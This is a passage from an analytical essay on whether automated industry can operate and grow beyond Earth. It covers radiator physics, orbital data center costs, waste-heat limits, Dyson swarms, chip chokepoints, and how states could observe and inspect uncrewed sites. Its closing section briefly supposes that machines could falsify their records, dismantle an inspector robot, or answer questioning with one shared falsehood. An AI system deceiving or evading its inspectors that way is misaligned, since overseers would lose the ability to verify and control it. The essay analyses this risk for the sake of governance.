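| 400 K (127°C) | 2,610 | 38,000 |

Computers can't run their radiators at the temperatures in the bottom rows of this table. Current AI chips slow down at about 85°C and their coolant has to be cooler than that, so Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60°C. A smelter could run its radiators much hotter, so heat constrains computing more than it constrains some heavy industry.

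The table also leaves out the heat a panel absorbs. Forethought subtracts 137 watts per square meter for sunlight and infrared from Earth, which leaves 633 at 20°C. That figure is slightly optimistic, because white paint that reflects sunlight still absorbs infrared about as well as it emits it, and correcting for this leaves about 585. An operator could more than make up the difference by turning the panel edge-on to the Sun.

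SpaceX's planned computing satellite, AI1, would have a 110-square-meter radiator and solar panels that produce up to 150 kilowatts (Schock 2026, *Starmind AI1*). If the radiator has two working sides and an emissivity of 0.9, it would have to run at about 48°C to shed the 120 kilowatts that the computers normally draw, and at about 67°C to shed 150. The first temperature is within Forethought's range and the second is above it, so the design looks workable at normal load, but with little margin. Splitting a 100-megawatt load among 833 such satellites would also avoid the need for one gigantic panel.

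The weight of the radiators is less certain. Those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding 100 megawatts would take 7,700 tonnes of radiators. Forethought expects 175 to 360 watts per kilogram from warmer carbon-fiber panels, which would cut the weight to between 280 and 570 tonnes, but nobody has flown such panels at this scale. *Space-CIM* (2026) aims to reduce the heat produced, using chips that do calculations inside their memory.

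### Dust and wear

Dust on the Moon and Mars makes cooling harder and blocks sunlight from solar panels. In 1973 the Soviet rover Lunokhod 2 apparently scooped up soil with its open lid and dropped it on its radiator when the lid closed. The rover overheated and failed soon afterward. On Mars, a dust storm ended the Opportunity rover's mission in 2018, and dust on the solar panels ended the InSight lander's mission in 2022. Lunar dust is also sharp, because no wind or water has rounded it, so it grinds down seals and joints. A mine would stir up far more of it than a rover.

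Machines can still run there. The Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance get their electricity from the decay of plutonium, so dusty skies don't stop them. In March 2025 a NASA device on the Blue Ghost lander used electric fields to clear lunar dust from glass and a radiator surface. A factory would need dust removal that works for years, on moving parts as well as flat surfaces.

Orbit has almost no dust, but solar cells still degrade there. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon cells lose 8 percent of their output a year. After five years they would produce 66 percent of their original output, so the operator has to launch an array about 50 percent larger than it would need if the cells didn't degrade. Cells made for long space missions can lose as little as 0.18 percent a year, but they cost roughly a hundred times as much per watt. Forethought favors the cheap ones because the computer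 chips they power will be out of date in five years anyway. A commercial satellite's short life is therefore partly a business decision, and the owner of a mine in the asteroid belt would probably choose longer-lasting cells.

### Repair, delay and robots

On Earth, a technician replaces a failed AI chip in minutes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this impracticable in space and suggest launching spares instead. Forethought estimates the cost of chip failures using data from a Meta cluster of 16,384 chips, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. It assumes that 9 percent of the remaining chips fail each year, which leaves 62 percent working after five years, so it adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. The right allowance depends on what the customer wants. Keeping average capacity at the planned level would take about 25 percent more hardware at the start, while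 keeping capacity at or above that level until the last day would take 60 percent more. Chips in orbit could also fail more or less often than Meta's.

Robots have done much less repair work in space than people have. Astronauts serviced the Hubble telescope on five missions between 1993 and 2009, replacing instruments and circuit boards. In 2020 a robotic craft called MEV-1 docked with a communications satellite that was running out of fuel and took over its steering for five years, but it didn't open or fix anything. NASA planned a more ambitious mission, OSAM-1, to refuel an old satellite that had no suitable port, but canceled it in 2024 after delays and rising costs.

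Distance makes remote repair slower. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and Soviet drivers steered the Lunokhod rovers from Earth despite that delay. A round trip to the asteroid belt takes at least 18 minutes and can take more than an hour. If an operator had to check a broken machine and correct a repair robot's movements ten times, the delay alone would add at least three hours. A loose cable could wait that long, but a leak or a fire would need a faster response.

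Delay matters less when engineers can fix the problem with software. After a memory chip on Voyager 1 failed in 2023, they moved its code elsewhere and got readable data back five months later, although each command took over 22 hours to arrive. Engineers could not fix InSight's heat probe, which had to hammer itself several meters into the ground on Mars. A person with a shovel could probably have buried it in an afternoon, but the team spent almost two years trying to help it remotely, even pressing on it with the lander's scoop, and it never got much deeper than its own length.

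Machines are becoming much better at moving by themselves. Starlink satellites make over 300,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers a year without human pilots, according to Forethought. In January 2026, NASA announced that Anthropic's AI model Claude had planned two drives for the Perseverance rover the month before, covering about 456 meters in total. Engineers checked the plans in a simulation before sending them. On Earth, robots at the Japanese company Fanuc have long built other robots for weeks at a time with nobody on the factory floor.

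But Fanuc's robots work with standard parts in a building designed for them, and technicians come when something breaks. Construction in space also still depends on people. Astronauts made more than a hundred spacewalks to assemble and maintain the International Space Station, and nobody has yet tried to assemble a large computing station in orbit with robots. For now, machines can run for years without people if they are simple enough to abandon when they fail. A factory that has to repair its own equipment is well beyond anything robots have done in space.

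### Orbital data centers

Data centers in low Earth orbit are the first commercial test of cheap, fast computers in space. They have to cope with radiation, heat and the lack of technicians, but not with dust or long signal delays. The main attraction is electricity. A solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, Forethought estimates, and needs almost no batteries. (Launching a data center also avoids local permits and protests.)

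Forethought compared the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years:

| Location and power supply | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Earth, on the power grid | 37.6 |
| Earth, off the grid with solar and gas | 36.8 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 |

The chips and other computing equipment cost $25.6 billion in every case, so even very cheap launches would save less than a fifth of the total. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter servers. Launching a kilogram costs about $1,500 today, and Forethought expects $100 if SpaceX can use each Starship, its new giant rocket, about ten times. Google's team projects about $200 by the mid-2030s if SpaceX averages some 180 Starship launches a year. At that price, launching a satellite like today's Starlinks would cost about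 $810 for each kilowatt of power per year of service. American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 for the same amount of electricity, but the $810 doesn't include the cost of building the satellite.

A few small computing systems already work in orbit. Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram satellite that the American company Starcloud launched in 2025, carried an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in data centers, and trained a small language model with it. A Chinese group has 12 computing satellites in orbit and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on them. They show that ordinary AI chips can work in orbit, but a single chip produces little heat and provides almost no evidence about failure rates in a large fleet.

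SpaceX has by far the largest plans. In January 2026 it applied to launch up to a million computing satellites, a network it now calls Starmind, and the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved them on November 25. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). It must also submit a final plan for disposing of dead satellites before using four of the six altitude bands, all four of them above 600 kilometers, where radiation is worse. On December 1, Nvidia announced a computing platform for the satellites called Kyber Galaxy, Wall (2026) reported in *The heart of Starmind*. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that the first prototypes will launch in 2027 at the earliest, Schock reports.

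Starship has made progress since Forethought's May study. It reached orbit for the first time on September 28, and on November 14 the launch tower caught its first returning upper stage, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The booster on that flight came down in the Gulf of Mexico instead of returning to the tower. SpaceX still has to show that it can refly the upper stage quickly and without costly heat shield repairs.

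Skeptics of orbital computing doubt its scale more than its basic engineering. In *Starmind* (2026), Canales forecasts a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which by its own account would take thousands of launches, but regulators have cleared only about 145 Starship launches a year. At the ratio in one of Forethought's scenarios, 145 launches would carry half a gigawatt, and 100 gigawatts would take about 27,000 launches. Canales also reviewed four independent cost models, which put computing in orbit at about 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed SpaceX's license. Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, called Starmind a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan," according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). But SpaceX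 has also warned its own investors that orbital computing is unproven and may never be profitable (Satellite Today, 2026).

The most useful objection to Forethought's numbers comes from a commenter on *will we really put data centers in space*, a forum discussion of the study. The commenter thinks Forethought allows only about $4 per watt for the satellite's body, subsystems and assembly, or $480,000 for a 120-kilowatt satellite. That is a hundredth of what competitive suppliers charge now. Mass production should lower prices a lot, but even $40 per watt would add $36 billion per gigawatt and roughly double the total cost. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on cheap satellites as well as cheap rockets.

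Forethought doesn't expect orbital data centers to matter much before 2030, but thinks they could provide much or even most of new computing capacity during the 2030s. Its slow scenario has about 4 gigawatts in orbit in 2031, and its fast one has up to 100 by the end of 2030. The fast scenario requires Starship to start deploying a new generation of Starlink satellites in 2026, which it has done, and to become rapidly reusable by 2027, which looks much harder. These forecasts leave out the possibility that AI transforms the engineering. If the data centers fail commercially, it will most likely be because computing on the ground stayed cheaper, so their failure would be weak evidence about whether machines can survive beyond Earth.

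### One worker and one machine in the same orbit

This comparison of the cost of supporting a worker and a machine in low Earth orbit assumes that launch costs the same per kilogram for both. The worker lives on a station like the International Space Station, with 60 tonnes of structure per resident, that lasts thirty years. The worker uses a tonne of supplies a year, and a new worker takes over every six months, traveling with three others in a 12.5-tonne capsule. The machine is a recent Starlink satellite, which weighs 575 kilograms and lasts five years.

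| Needed per year | One worker | One machine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of structure | 2.0 tonnes | 0.115 tonnes |
| Supplies | 1.0 tonne | none separately |
| Travel | 6.2 tonnes | none separately |
| Total | 9.2 tonnes | 0.115 tonnes |
| Launch at $3,600 per kilogram | $33 million | $410,000 |
| Launch at $200 per kilogram | $1.8 million | $23,000 |

The worker needs about 80 times as much mass as the machine. Cheaper rockets don't change that ratio, but they shrink the difference in launch costs from about $33 million a year to $1.8 million. An employer might well pay that much more for an exceptional mechanic.

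The machine's advantage is larger at actual prices. In 2019 NASA's inspector general estimated that a seat on SpaceX's capsule cost $55 million. A worker who needs two seats a year and $12 million of supplies, at NASA's 2019 prices, therefore costs $122 million a year. If a satellite costs $3 million to build and launch, in line with Forethought's "low millions," and lasts five years, it costs $600,000 a year. The worker costs about 200 times as much. Using the station's whole budget, at $430 million per resident, raises the ratio to about 700.

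But a communications satellite can't do a mechanic's job. A repair robot that weighed ten times as much as the satellite and took ten times as long as a human mechanic would need slightly more mass per repair than the human does. People could also justify the mass needed to support them by making machines last longer. If a resident mechanic doubled the life of nearby satellites, each satellite would need about 58 kilograms less replacement mass a year, so the mechanic would need about 160 satellites within reach to justify 9.2 tonnes of support. Google's proposed design puts 81 satellites in a cluster one kilometer in radius. Two such clusters beside a station would just about justify one mechanic, until robots could do the same repairs.

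## How much industry could grow beyond Earth, and how long it would need Earth

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and people use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of fuel and electricity. If this use kept doubling, it would equal all the sunlight striking Earth after about 13 doublings and the Sun's whole output after about 44. Most of the possible growth in energy use would therefore have to happen beyond Earth.

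How soon that matters depends on the growth rate. Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year during the industrial era, according to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. At that pace it doubles every 35 years, so it would take about 450 years to complete the 13 doublings needed to match the sunlight striking Earth, and about 1,500 years to complete 44. Growth could be much faster if robots did all the work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on American industry that output could then double roughly every year. If energy use kept up with output, the 13 doublings would take about 13 years.

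The practical limits on Earth are lower. Solar panels on all the planet's land would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, according to Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026). That is 300 times today's energy use, or about eight doublings. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a higher figure of about 3,000 times, but that is more than all the sunlight that reaches land, so panels would have to cover much of the oceans as well.

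### Waste heat

Heat would become a problem before sunlight ran out. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which Earth, like a satellite, can shed only as infrared light. Balbi and Lingam estimate the resulting warming as

ΔT = T₀ [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

Here Q is the waste heat per square meter of Earth's surface, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square meter), A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (about 0.3), and T₀ is the average surface temperature (288 K). Q is now about 0.04 watts per square meter, while the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 2.7. Six doublings of energy use would make the two about equal:

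| Doublings from today | Waste heat, watts per square meter | Warming, °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 41 | 12 |
| 12 | 164 | 40 |

Balbi and Lingam cite ecological models in which rapid warming of about 6°C could collapse the world's biodiversity. Other research they cite suggests that 12°C would make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people. At around 42°C, the planet could start losing its water to space. If the energy comes from fuel or reactors, the limit is therefore about nine doublings, four fewer than the limit set by sunlight alone. It is probably lower still, because the formula ignores feedbacks such as the extra water vapor that warm air holds.

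Solar panels on the ground add less heat than nuclear plants, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected. A perfectly black panel on ground that reflects 30 percent adds 0.3 watts for each watt it absorbs. A panel with 20 percent efficiency has to absorb five watts to produce one watt of electricity, so it adds 1.5 watts of heat, about half of what a nuclear plant releases for the same electricity. Panels floating on the ocean, which is already dark, would add almost none. Covering the planet with black panels would warm it by about 27°C.

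To use much more energy without overheating people, an economy would have to move its factories and computers off Earth as well as its solar panels. Power beamed down from orbit would add heat to Earth, because it would come from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet.

Machines could tolerate much more warming than people. With 12°C of warming, much of Earth's surface would be asymmetrically habitable, and whoever ran the industry might not care. Waste heat would therefore push industry into space only if people could still enforce a limit on it, or if the industry's owners wanted to keep Earth livable.

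### Swarms of solar collectors

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, modeled how quickly robots could build one out of the planet Mercury. They wanted to show that an advanced civilization could easily send probes to other galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has seen any aliens.

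In the model, robots start with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. The panels turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, and a tenth of that power is used to launch material into space, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Factories take five years to turn the material into collectors and put them into orbit. The collectors then beam power back to Mercury, which lets the robots launch more material. About half of the planet's material is suitable for making collectors, which weigh 3.92 kilograms per square meter, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimeter thick.

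If the robots lift only usable material, the first square kilometer of collector provides enough power in five years to lift material for about 1,300 more. Each new collector starts work after a five-year delay, but once several generations overlap, the total area doubles every seven or eight months. Armstrong and Sandberg found that the robots would use up Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, and would remove most of it in the last four years.

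*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that the power used on Mercury would also heat the planet. If all the Sun's output went there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. The essay assumes that half the power lifts material and half becomes heat, which is more generous than the original model's assumption. Even so, lifting the whole planet would take about 850 years at 2,000 K, hot enough to melt much of its rock, and about half a million years at 400 K, still too hot for most electronics.

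That objection rules out the 31-year schedule for Mercury, but it is much weaker against the general idea. Collectors could be far thinner. Armstrong and Sandberg think a film about a thousandth of a millimeter thick, on a frame of struts, would be enough. Robots could also mine asteroids, which are spread out enough to shed heat easily and have such weak gravity that lifting material off them takes little energy. But the asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass. Even if every kilogram were usable, a full swarm made from the belt at Mercury's distance from the Sun could average only about seven thousandths of a millimeter thick.

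Stone, whose forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* was discussed earlier, reworked the model to include asteroids, closer orbits and the cost of refining materials. Stone expects a full swarm to take 20 to 60 years, but called this range a subjective opinion and had not published the calculations. The post describes three stages at which one actor could take lasting control of humanity's future: first by dominating Earth through AI or self-replicating machines, then by dominating the Sun's energy, and finally by getting a head start in reaching other stars. Stone guesses that the contest on Earth will determine about 70 percent of the long-term future and the contest over the Sun nearly all the rest.

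Stone writes that a thousandth of a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, but that figure is about a thousand times too high and fits a complete swarm instead. With collectors that are one-third efficient, a thousandth of a swarm would supply about 1.3 × 10²³ watts, or 750,000 times the sunlight striking Earth. That is still about 6 billion times as much power as people use today, so the correction hardly weakens Stone's point.

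Stone also worries that a small head start could be decisive, because four years after the first actor's growth takes off, a rival would need about 80 times the original investment to catch up. That figure is right for the model's growth rate, but a lead doesn't grow in relative terms when both sides grow at the same constant rate. If two companies both double every seven or eight months and one starts a year earlier, it stays about three times as large as the other. When the first company runs out of sunlight or material, the second catches up. The lead lasts only if the first company claims the best orbits and asteroids, or keeps rivals from launching.

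An industry in space could match Earth's with far less than a full swarm of solar collectors. Collectors with one-third efficiency at Earth's distance from the Sun would need to cover about 44,000 square kilometers, slightly more than Denmark, to supply as much power as people use today. At Armstrong and Sandberg's weight per square meter, they would weigh about 170 million tonnes, as much as the steel the world makes in about five weeks. The concern about bargaining power assumes an industry of roughly this size, so it does not depend on whether anyone can dismantle a planet.

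These models show what physics allows, but they are weak evidence about dates. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to automate any task that a person can perform. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to build. The essay proposes that researchers define a technology precisely, specify how many AI workers there are and what machines they control, and then estimate how long those workers would need to build it. It gives no estimate for a Dyson swarm and mentions Binder's study of solar power as the only public example of such work.

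Epoch AI also defends this kind of forecasting by citing early successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid-fueled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it picked favorable examples. Tsiolkovsky showed only that such rockets were possible, and no one could have predicted the 1944 date from the physics alone.

### The contest on Earth

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson works out the earlier objection that one actor could become dominant without leaving Earth. With ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of world output. But if AI and robots can do all the work, more output pays for more workers, who produce more output, so a larger economy may also grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

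Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that sets the pace. Suppose two blocs that don't trade start with 60 and 40 percent of world output. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, it has 86 percent. If it grows 300-fold, which is about how much more energy Binder thinks solar panels on land could supply, it has more than 99 percent. On this model, Earth alone has enough room for one bloc to become dominant.

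Davidson considers several objections to this argument. A country with less than half of world output could not win this way, because the others could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country that cut itself off would also lose supplies it can't make. Davidson illustrates this loss with a threefold drop in output, and thinks a leader might accept it if fast growth would soon make up for it. Davidson is most convinced by the objection that others could copy the leader's technology. The leader has to invent each new technology, while everyone else can buy a robot and take it apart. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services to factories in Germany, which would put many of the new machines outside the United States.

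Davidson argues that space matters mainly because it could make a lead permanent. A country with 90 percent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others would then catch up. They could not catch up if it had already taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could take more than 90 percent of those resources.

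Even if one bloc could win on Earth, growth there would not last long. An economy that doubled every year would reach Binder's limit for solar panels on land in about eight years. Its owners would probably start building in space before then, so the contests on Earth and in space might overlap.

Energy is also a poor measure of wealth. The United States uses about as much energy as it did in 2000, although its economy has grown by well over half since then. A company with a billion times more energy would not be a billion times richer if its customers mostly wanted things that energy can't produce, such as apartments in Paris. *Tech I'm skeptical of and why* raises a similar problem for asteroid mining. Some asteroids are rich in platinum-group metals, but catalytic converters for cars use about 85 percent of the world's palladium and 90 percent of its rhodium. If drivers switched to electric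 cars while a mining mission was under way, the metals might sell for less than the mission cost.

Computing is the most likely exception, because its results can travel to customers by radio. But it also has a lot of room to grow on Earth. Forethought's study of physical limits suggests that AI's share of the world's electricity could grow 100-fold. If total energy use also grew 3,000-fold, AI could use 300,000 times as much power as today before anyone needed to leave Earth.

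The objection about value is a good reason to doubt that investors will soon pay for a huge industry in space, but a weaker reason to dismiss its effect on bargaining. Factories that made nothing people wanted to buy could still make more factories, computers and weapons, and their owners would then depend even less on customers.

### Industrial closure

Plentiful sunlight does not make an industry self-sufficient if its closure is low. Suppose an industry beyond Earth grows to a billion tonnes, about six times the weight of the collectors needed to match today's energy use. With 90 percent closure by mass, Earth has to supply the other 10 percent, or 100 million tonnes. This table shows how long the launches would take at 100,000 tonnes a year:

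| Closure | Tonnes needed from Earth | Years of launches | Largest industry the launches could maintain, in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 million | 1,000 | 20 million |
| 99% | 10 million | 100 | 200 million |
| 99.9% | 1 million | 10 | 2 billion |

The last column assumes that imported parts wear out after 20 years. On that assumption, the estimates of 1,000 and 100 years are too optimistic, because only the industry with 99.9 percent closure could reach a billion tonnes. It would take about 14 years instead of ten, because some imports would replace worn parts. At 99 percent closure, a billion-tonne industry would need 500,000 tonnes of replacement parts a year, five times what the rockets could carry, so growth would stop at 200 million tonnes.

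Launching 100,000 tonnes a year would take 1,000 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes, about seven times as many Starship launches as regulators now allow. A delivery to the Moon or Mars would need extra flights to carry propellant.

Launch capacity could grow, though. If it started at 100,000 tonnes a year and doubled annually, rockets could deliver even the 100 million tonnes in about ten years. In the tenth year they would make about 1,400 flights a day. A country could make up for poor closure with more rockets, but it would then depend heavily on launch sites, which are large, fixed and easy for a government to shut.

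Potapov expects closure to rise in stages but gives no percentages. The bulkiest goods would probably come first, because they cost the most to ship and are the simplest to make. Soil for shielding only needs to be dug up, and metal for frames needs a smelter. Wires, motors and solar cells need purer materials and more careful work. Potapov uses Mars as an example because its air and ice contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, and its rocks probably contain many of the rarer elements. Uranium or thorium there could also fuel reactors. The Moon is closer but has very little carbon, which is used to make plastics, lubricants and steel.

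If Potapov is right that the raw materials exist, the hard part is fitting thousands of industrial processes into a small place with no outside suppliers. Armstrong and Sandberg mention two paper designs from 1980, a self-replicating lunar factory by NASA and a probe by Robert Freitas. The self-copying part of Freitas's probe would have weighed 500 tons and would have needed 500 years to make one copy, mostly because it gathered fuel so slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg's own design weighs 30 grams, on the reasoning that an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. The gap between these two weights shows how little anyone knows about how small a workable factory could be.

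### Parts that would be hardest to make

Power equipment may be among the easier things to copy. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for a fast-growing economy on Earth, with thin panels that need to last only a year. With storage and transmission over 1,000 kilometers, the system would take about ten days to produce the energy used to build it. If factories and supply-chain delays are included, it could double about every 16 days. The design depends on cheap robot labor and a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make at scale. It also uses Earth's ores, air and water, so it would probably take longer to copy on an asteroid.

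Binder expects robots and chips to be harder, because their supply chains are much longer. Chips are probably the hardest. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts. Chip factories also need extremely pure silicon, gases and chemicals, many of which come from only a few companies. Davidson doubts that any country could make advanced chips alone without a large temporary loss of output, and a settlement on Mars would have far fewer factories than a country.

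Chips are also very light for what they do. The world's chipmakers use around 12 billion square inches of silicon wafer a year, weighing about 14,000 tonnes. A rocket that carries 100 tonnes could lift all of it in 140 flights, though finished circuit boards would weigh more. An industry in space would therefore have little commercial reason to make its own chips early on, and might keep buying them from Earth long after it made nearly everything else itself.

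That would leave Earth with a chokepoint that closure by mass doesn't show. An industry could make 99.9 percent of its mass locally and still depend on Earth in the long run if every robot needed a chip made there. But an embargo would work slowly. If 9 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, the rate that Forethought's study of orbital data centers assumed, half would still be working after seven years. The industry could also stockpile spare parts before an embargo. At 99.9 percent closure, a ten-year stock for a billion-tonne industry would weigh 500,000 tonnes, or 0.05 percent of the industry's mass.

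An industry beyond Earth could also make do with worse chips. A pump or a smelter can run on the kind of chip made in the 1980s, which takes much simpler equipment to produce. Advanced AI needs far more computing, so on old chips it would run slowly or use enormous amounts of power, but an industry near the Sun would have plenty of power. An embargo might therefore slow such an industry without stopping it, especially if its owners had started building a simple chip factory years before.

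Potapov's estimate of several decades to a century for an autonomous base seems reasonable if robots improve steadily. It would probably be too long if automated industry doubled every year, because the AI systems that ran the factories could also redesign chipmaking for Mars. They could send the design there by radio, so an embargo on rockets would not stop it.

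## Controlling places where people cannot live

A government can put pressure on an industry in the asteroid belt from Earth by stopping chip exports or closing a launch site. But most control requires someone to find out what is happening at a distant site and be able to stop it. The argument's fifth premise is that both are harder when no people are there. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have studied the same problem on Earth, and much of their work suggests that living in a place matters less than being able to get there in time.

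### Title, distance and command

In 1884 and 1885, 14 states met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming land in Africa, without consulting any Africans. Their treaty set out the principle of effective occupation, which required more than raising a flag. A power had to establish enough authority to protect existing rights and freedom of trade, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*. That meant officials and police, but not necessarily settlers. The rule applied only to the coast, and European powers often claimed land in the interior without meeting it, according to Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference*.

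The test is easier to meet where nobody lives. In 1931 an arbitrator awarded Clipperton, an uninhabited coral island in the Pacific, to France instead of Mexico. France had done little more than proclaim its sovereignty from a passing ship in 1858, but the arbitrator thought that was enough for an empty island that no other state controlled. On that reasoning, a state could gain valid title to an asteroid with robots alone if the Outer Space Treaty did not forbid such claims, though others could still ignore that title.

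The economist Kenneth Boulding studied the strength needed to enforce a claim. Boulding's 1962 book *Conflict and Defense* introduced the loss-of-strength gradient, which Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, summarizes in Boulding's own words as "the further, the weaker." Boulding drew it as a straight line, which in symbols is

S(d) = S₀ − gd

Here S₀ is a party's strength at home, d is the distance from home, and g is the strength it loses per unit of distance. A weaker party is safe at home, or "unconditionally viable," if its strength there is greater than the strength the stronger party has left when it arrives.

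Suppose Earth's governments have 100 units of strength at home but lose 95 of them on the way to the asteroid belt. An industry there with 10 units could hold off the remaining 5, but it could not attack Earth because its own strength would run out long before it arrived. The governments could gain the advantage by moving 20 of their units to a base beside the industry. According to *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016), Boulding favored forward bases for this reason and thought stationing American forces in Europe made more sense than adding to their total strength.

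Some evidence supports the gradient. Pickering tested ten measures of distance against the record of wars from 1946 to 2001 and concluded that distance still matters. Buhaug (2010), in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?*, used the same theory to predict that civil wars break out farther from the capital in stronger states. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* describes an experiment in which players were more likely to hold exclusive territories when the fixed cost of entering a conflict was higher. Entering a conflict in the asteroid belt would be very expensive, so the first occupant of a site there might face few challengers.

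Miles are a poor measure of distance in space, however. Schelling (1963), reviewing Boulding's book in *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, pointed out that one could measure distance by the cost of transport instead. In space that cost depends mostly on how much a rocket has to change its speed. Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 9.4 kilometers per second, and leaving that orbit for Mars takes only about 3.6 more, so a spacecraft 400 kilometers up has already made most of the speed change needed to set off for Mars.

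Sending a load down to Earth is also much easier than sending one up, because escaping the Moon takes only 2.4 kilometers per second and escaping a small asteroid takes almost nothing. Boulding's formula would therefore need a larger loss-of-strength gradient, g, for Earth than for its opponent.

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that whoever dominated Earth's orbit could dominate the planet, while settlements farther out would drift away from Earth politically and could turn asteroids into weapons. Anything that falls from deep space hits the top of the atmosphere at 11 kilometers per second or more, with at least about 15 times the energy of its own weight in TNT. Deudney therefore recommends not colonizing space at all. The physics is sound, but Deudney's forecast of hostility is mostly about human colonists, who might want independence for reasons that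 machines would not share.

Difficult terrain has protected people from states before. James C. Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) describes how people in the highlands of Southeast Asia spent centuries avoiding the taxes, conscription and slavery of the rice-growing kingdoms in the valleys. An army that could cross a plain in days might need weeks to cover the same distance in the mountains. Many hill people also grew root crops, which tax collectors could not easily find or count, instead of rice, which ripens all at once in open fields. A huge array of solar panels is like a rice field, while the small, dormant machine "seeds" that Ivliev describes are more like root crops. But Scott thinks the highlands largely lost this protection after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones made them easier to reach. Better spacecraft could similarly weaken the asteroid belt's protection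 by making it easier to reach.

States have also controlled places that they didn't occupy. Posen (2003) argues in *Command of the Commons* that the United States commanded the sea, space and most of the world's airspace. Other countries could use these areas in peacetime, but the United States made far more military use of them, could credibly threaten to keep others out, and would win any fight over them. This let it go to war at short notice in places where it had few permanent forces, such as Afghanistan in 2001. Britain's navy had once commanded the sea too, but it could strike inland only as far as its guns could fire.

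Command of a passage did not give the United States control of everything beyond it. Posen found that weaker opponents could fight effectively in city streets, in mountains and in the air below 15,000 feet. *Contested Commons* (2010), from the Washington research group CNAS, argued that cheaper anti-ship missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks would also challenge American dominance of the commons. A state that commanded the routes out of Earth orbit, perhaps with interceptors based there, could decide who reached the asteroid belt. It would have much less control over a factory already there that no longer needed deliveries.

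### Observing, inspecting, punishing and trusting

Controlling a distant site involves observing it, inspecting it, punishing disobedience, and finding agents who will obey without supervision. Replacing people with machines makes some of these tasks easier and others harder.

Observation may be the easiest, because industry gives off heat. An asteroid one kilometer across in the middle of the belt absorbs about 140 megawatts of sunlight and radiates it as infrared. A one-gigawatt factory on its surface would radiate about seven times as much. Infrared telescopes near Earth have already measured many thousands of asteroids in the belt, so they could probably detect such a change, unless the operator radiated the heat away from Earth. But heat shows only how much power a site uses, so a chip factory could look the same as a weapons plant.

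People at a site also reveal what happens there in ways that machines don't: they write home, complain, sell secrets and sometimes report their employers. Machines can send far more complete records than any human crew, including every instruction they carried out, but those records are only as trustworthy as the software that writes them.

Sites need inspection because they can look harmless from outside. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret program to enrich uranium. Satellites had photographed some of the buildings, but analysts did not work out what they were for. International inspectors uncovered the program within months of the war by visiting the sites and with a defector's help.

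A robot could do much of an inspector's work, and the inspecting government could install it when the site was built. It would need seals to reveal tampering and a secret key to sign its pictures, so that nobody could replace them with fakes. But it would spend years alone among the machines it was watching, and they might be able to take it apart. Inspectors would also lose the chance to interview human workers separately and compare their stories. Questioning AI systems this way may not work, because a thousand copies of one system might all give the same false answer.

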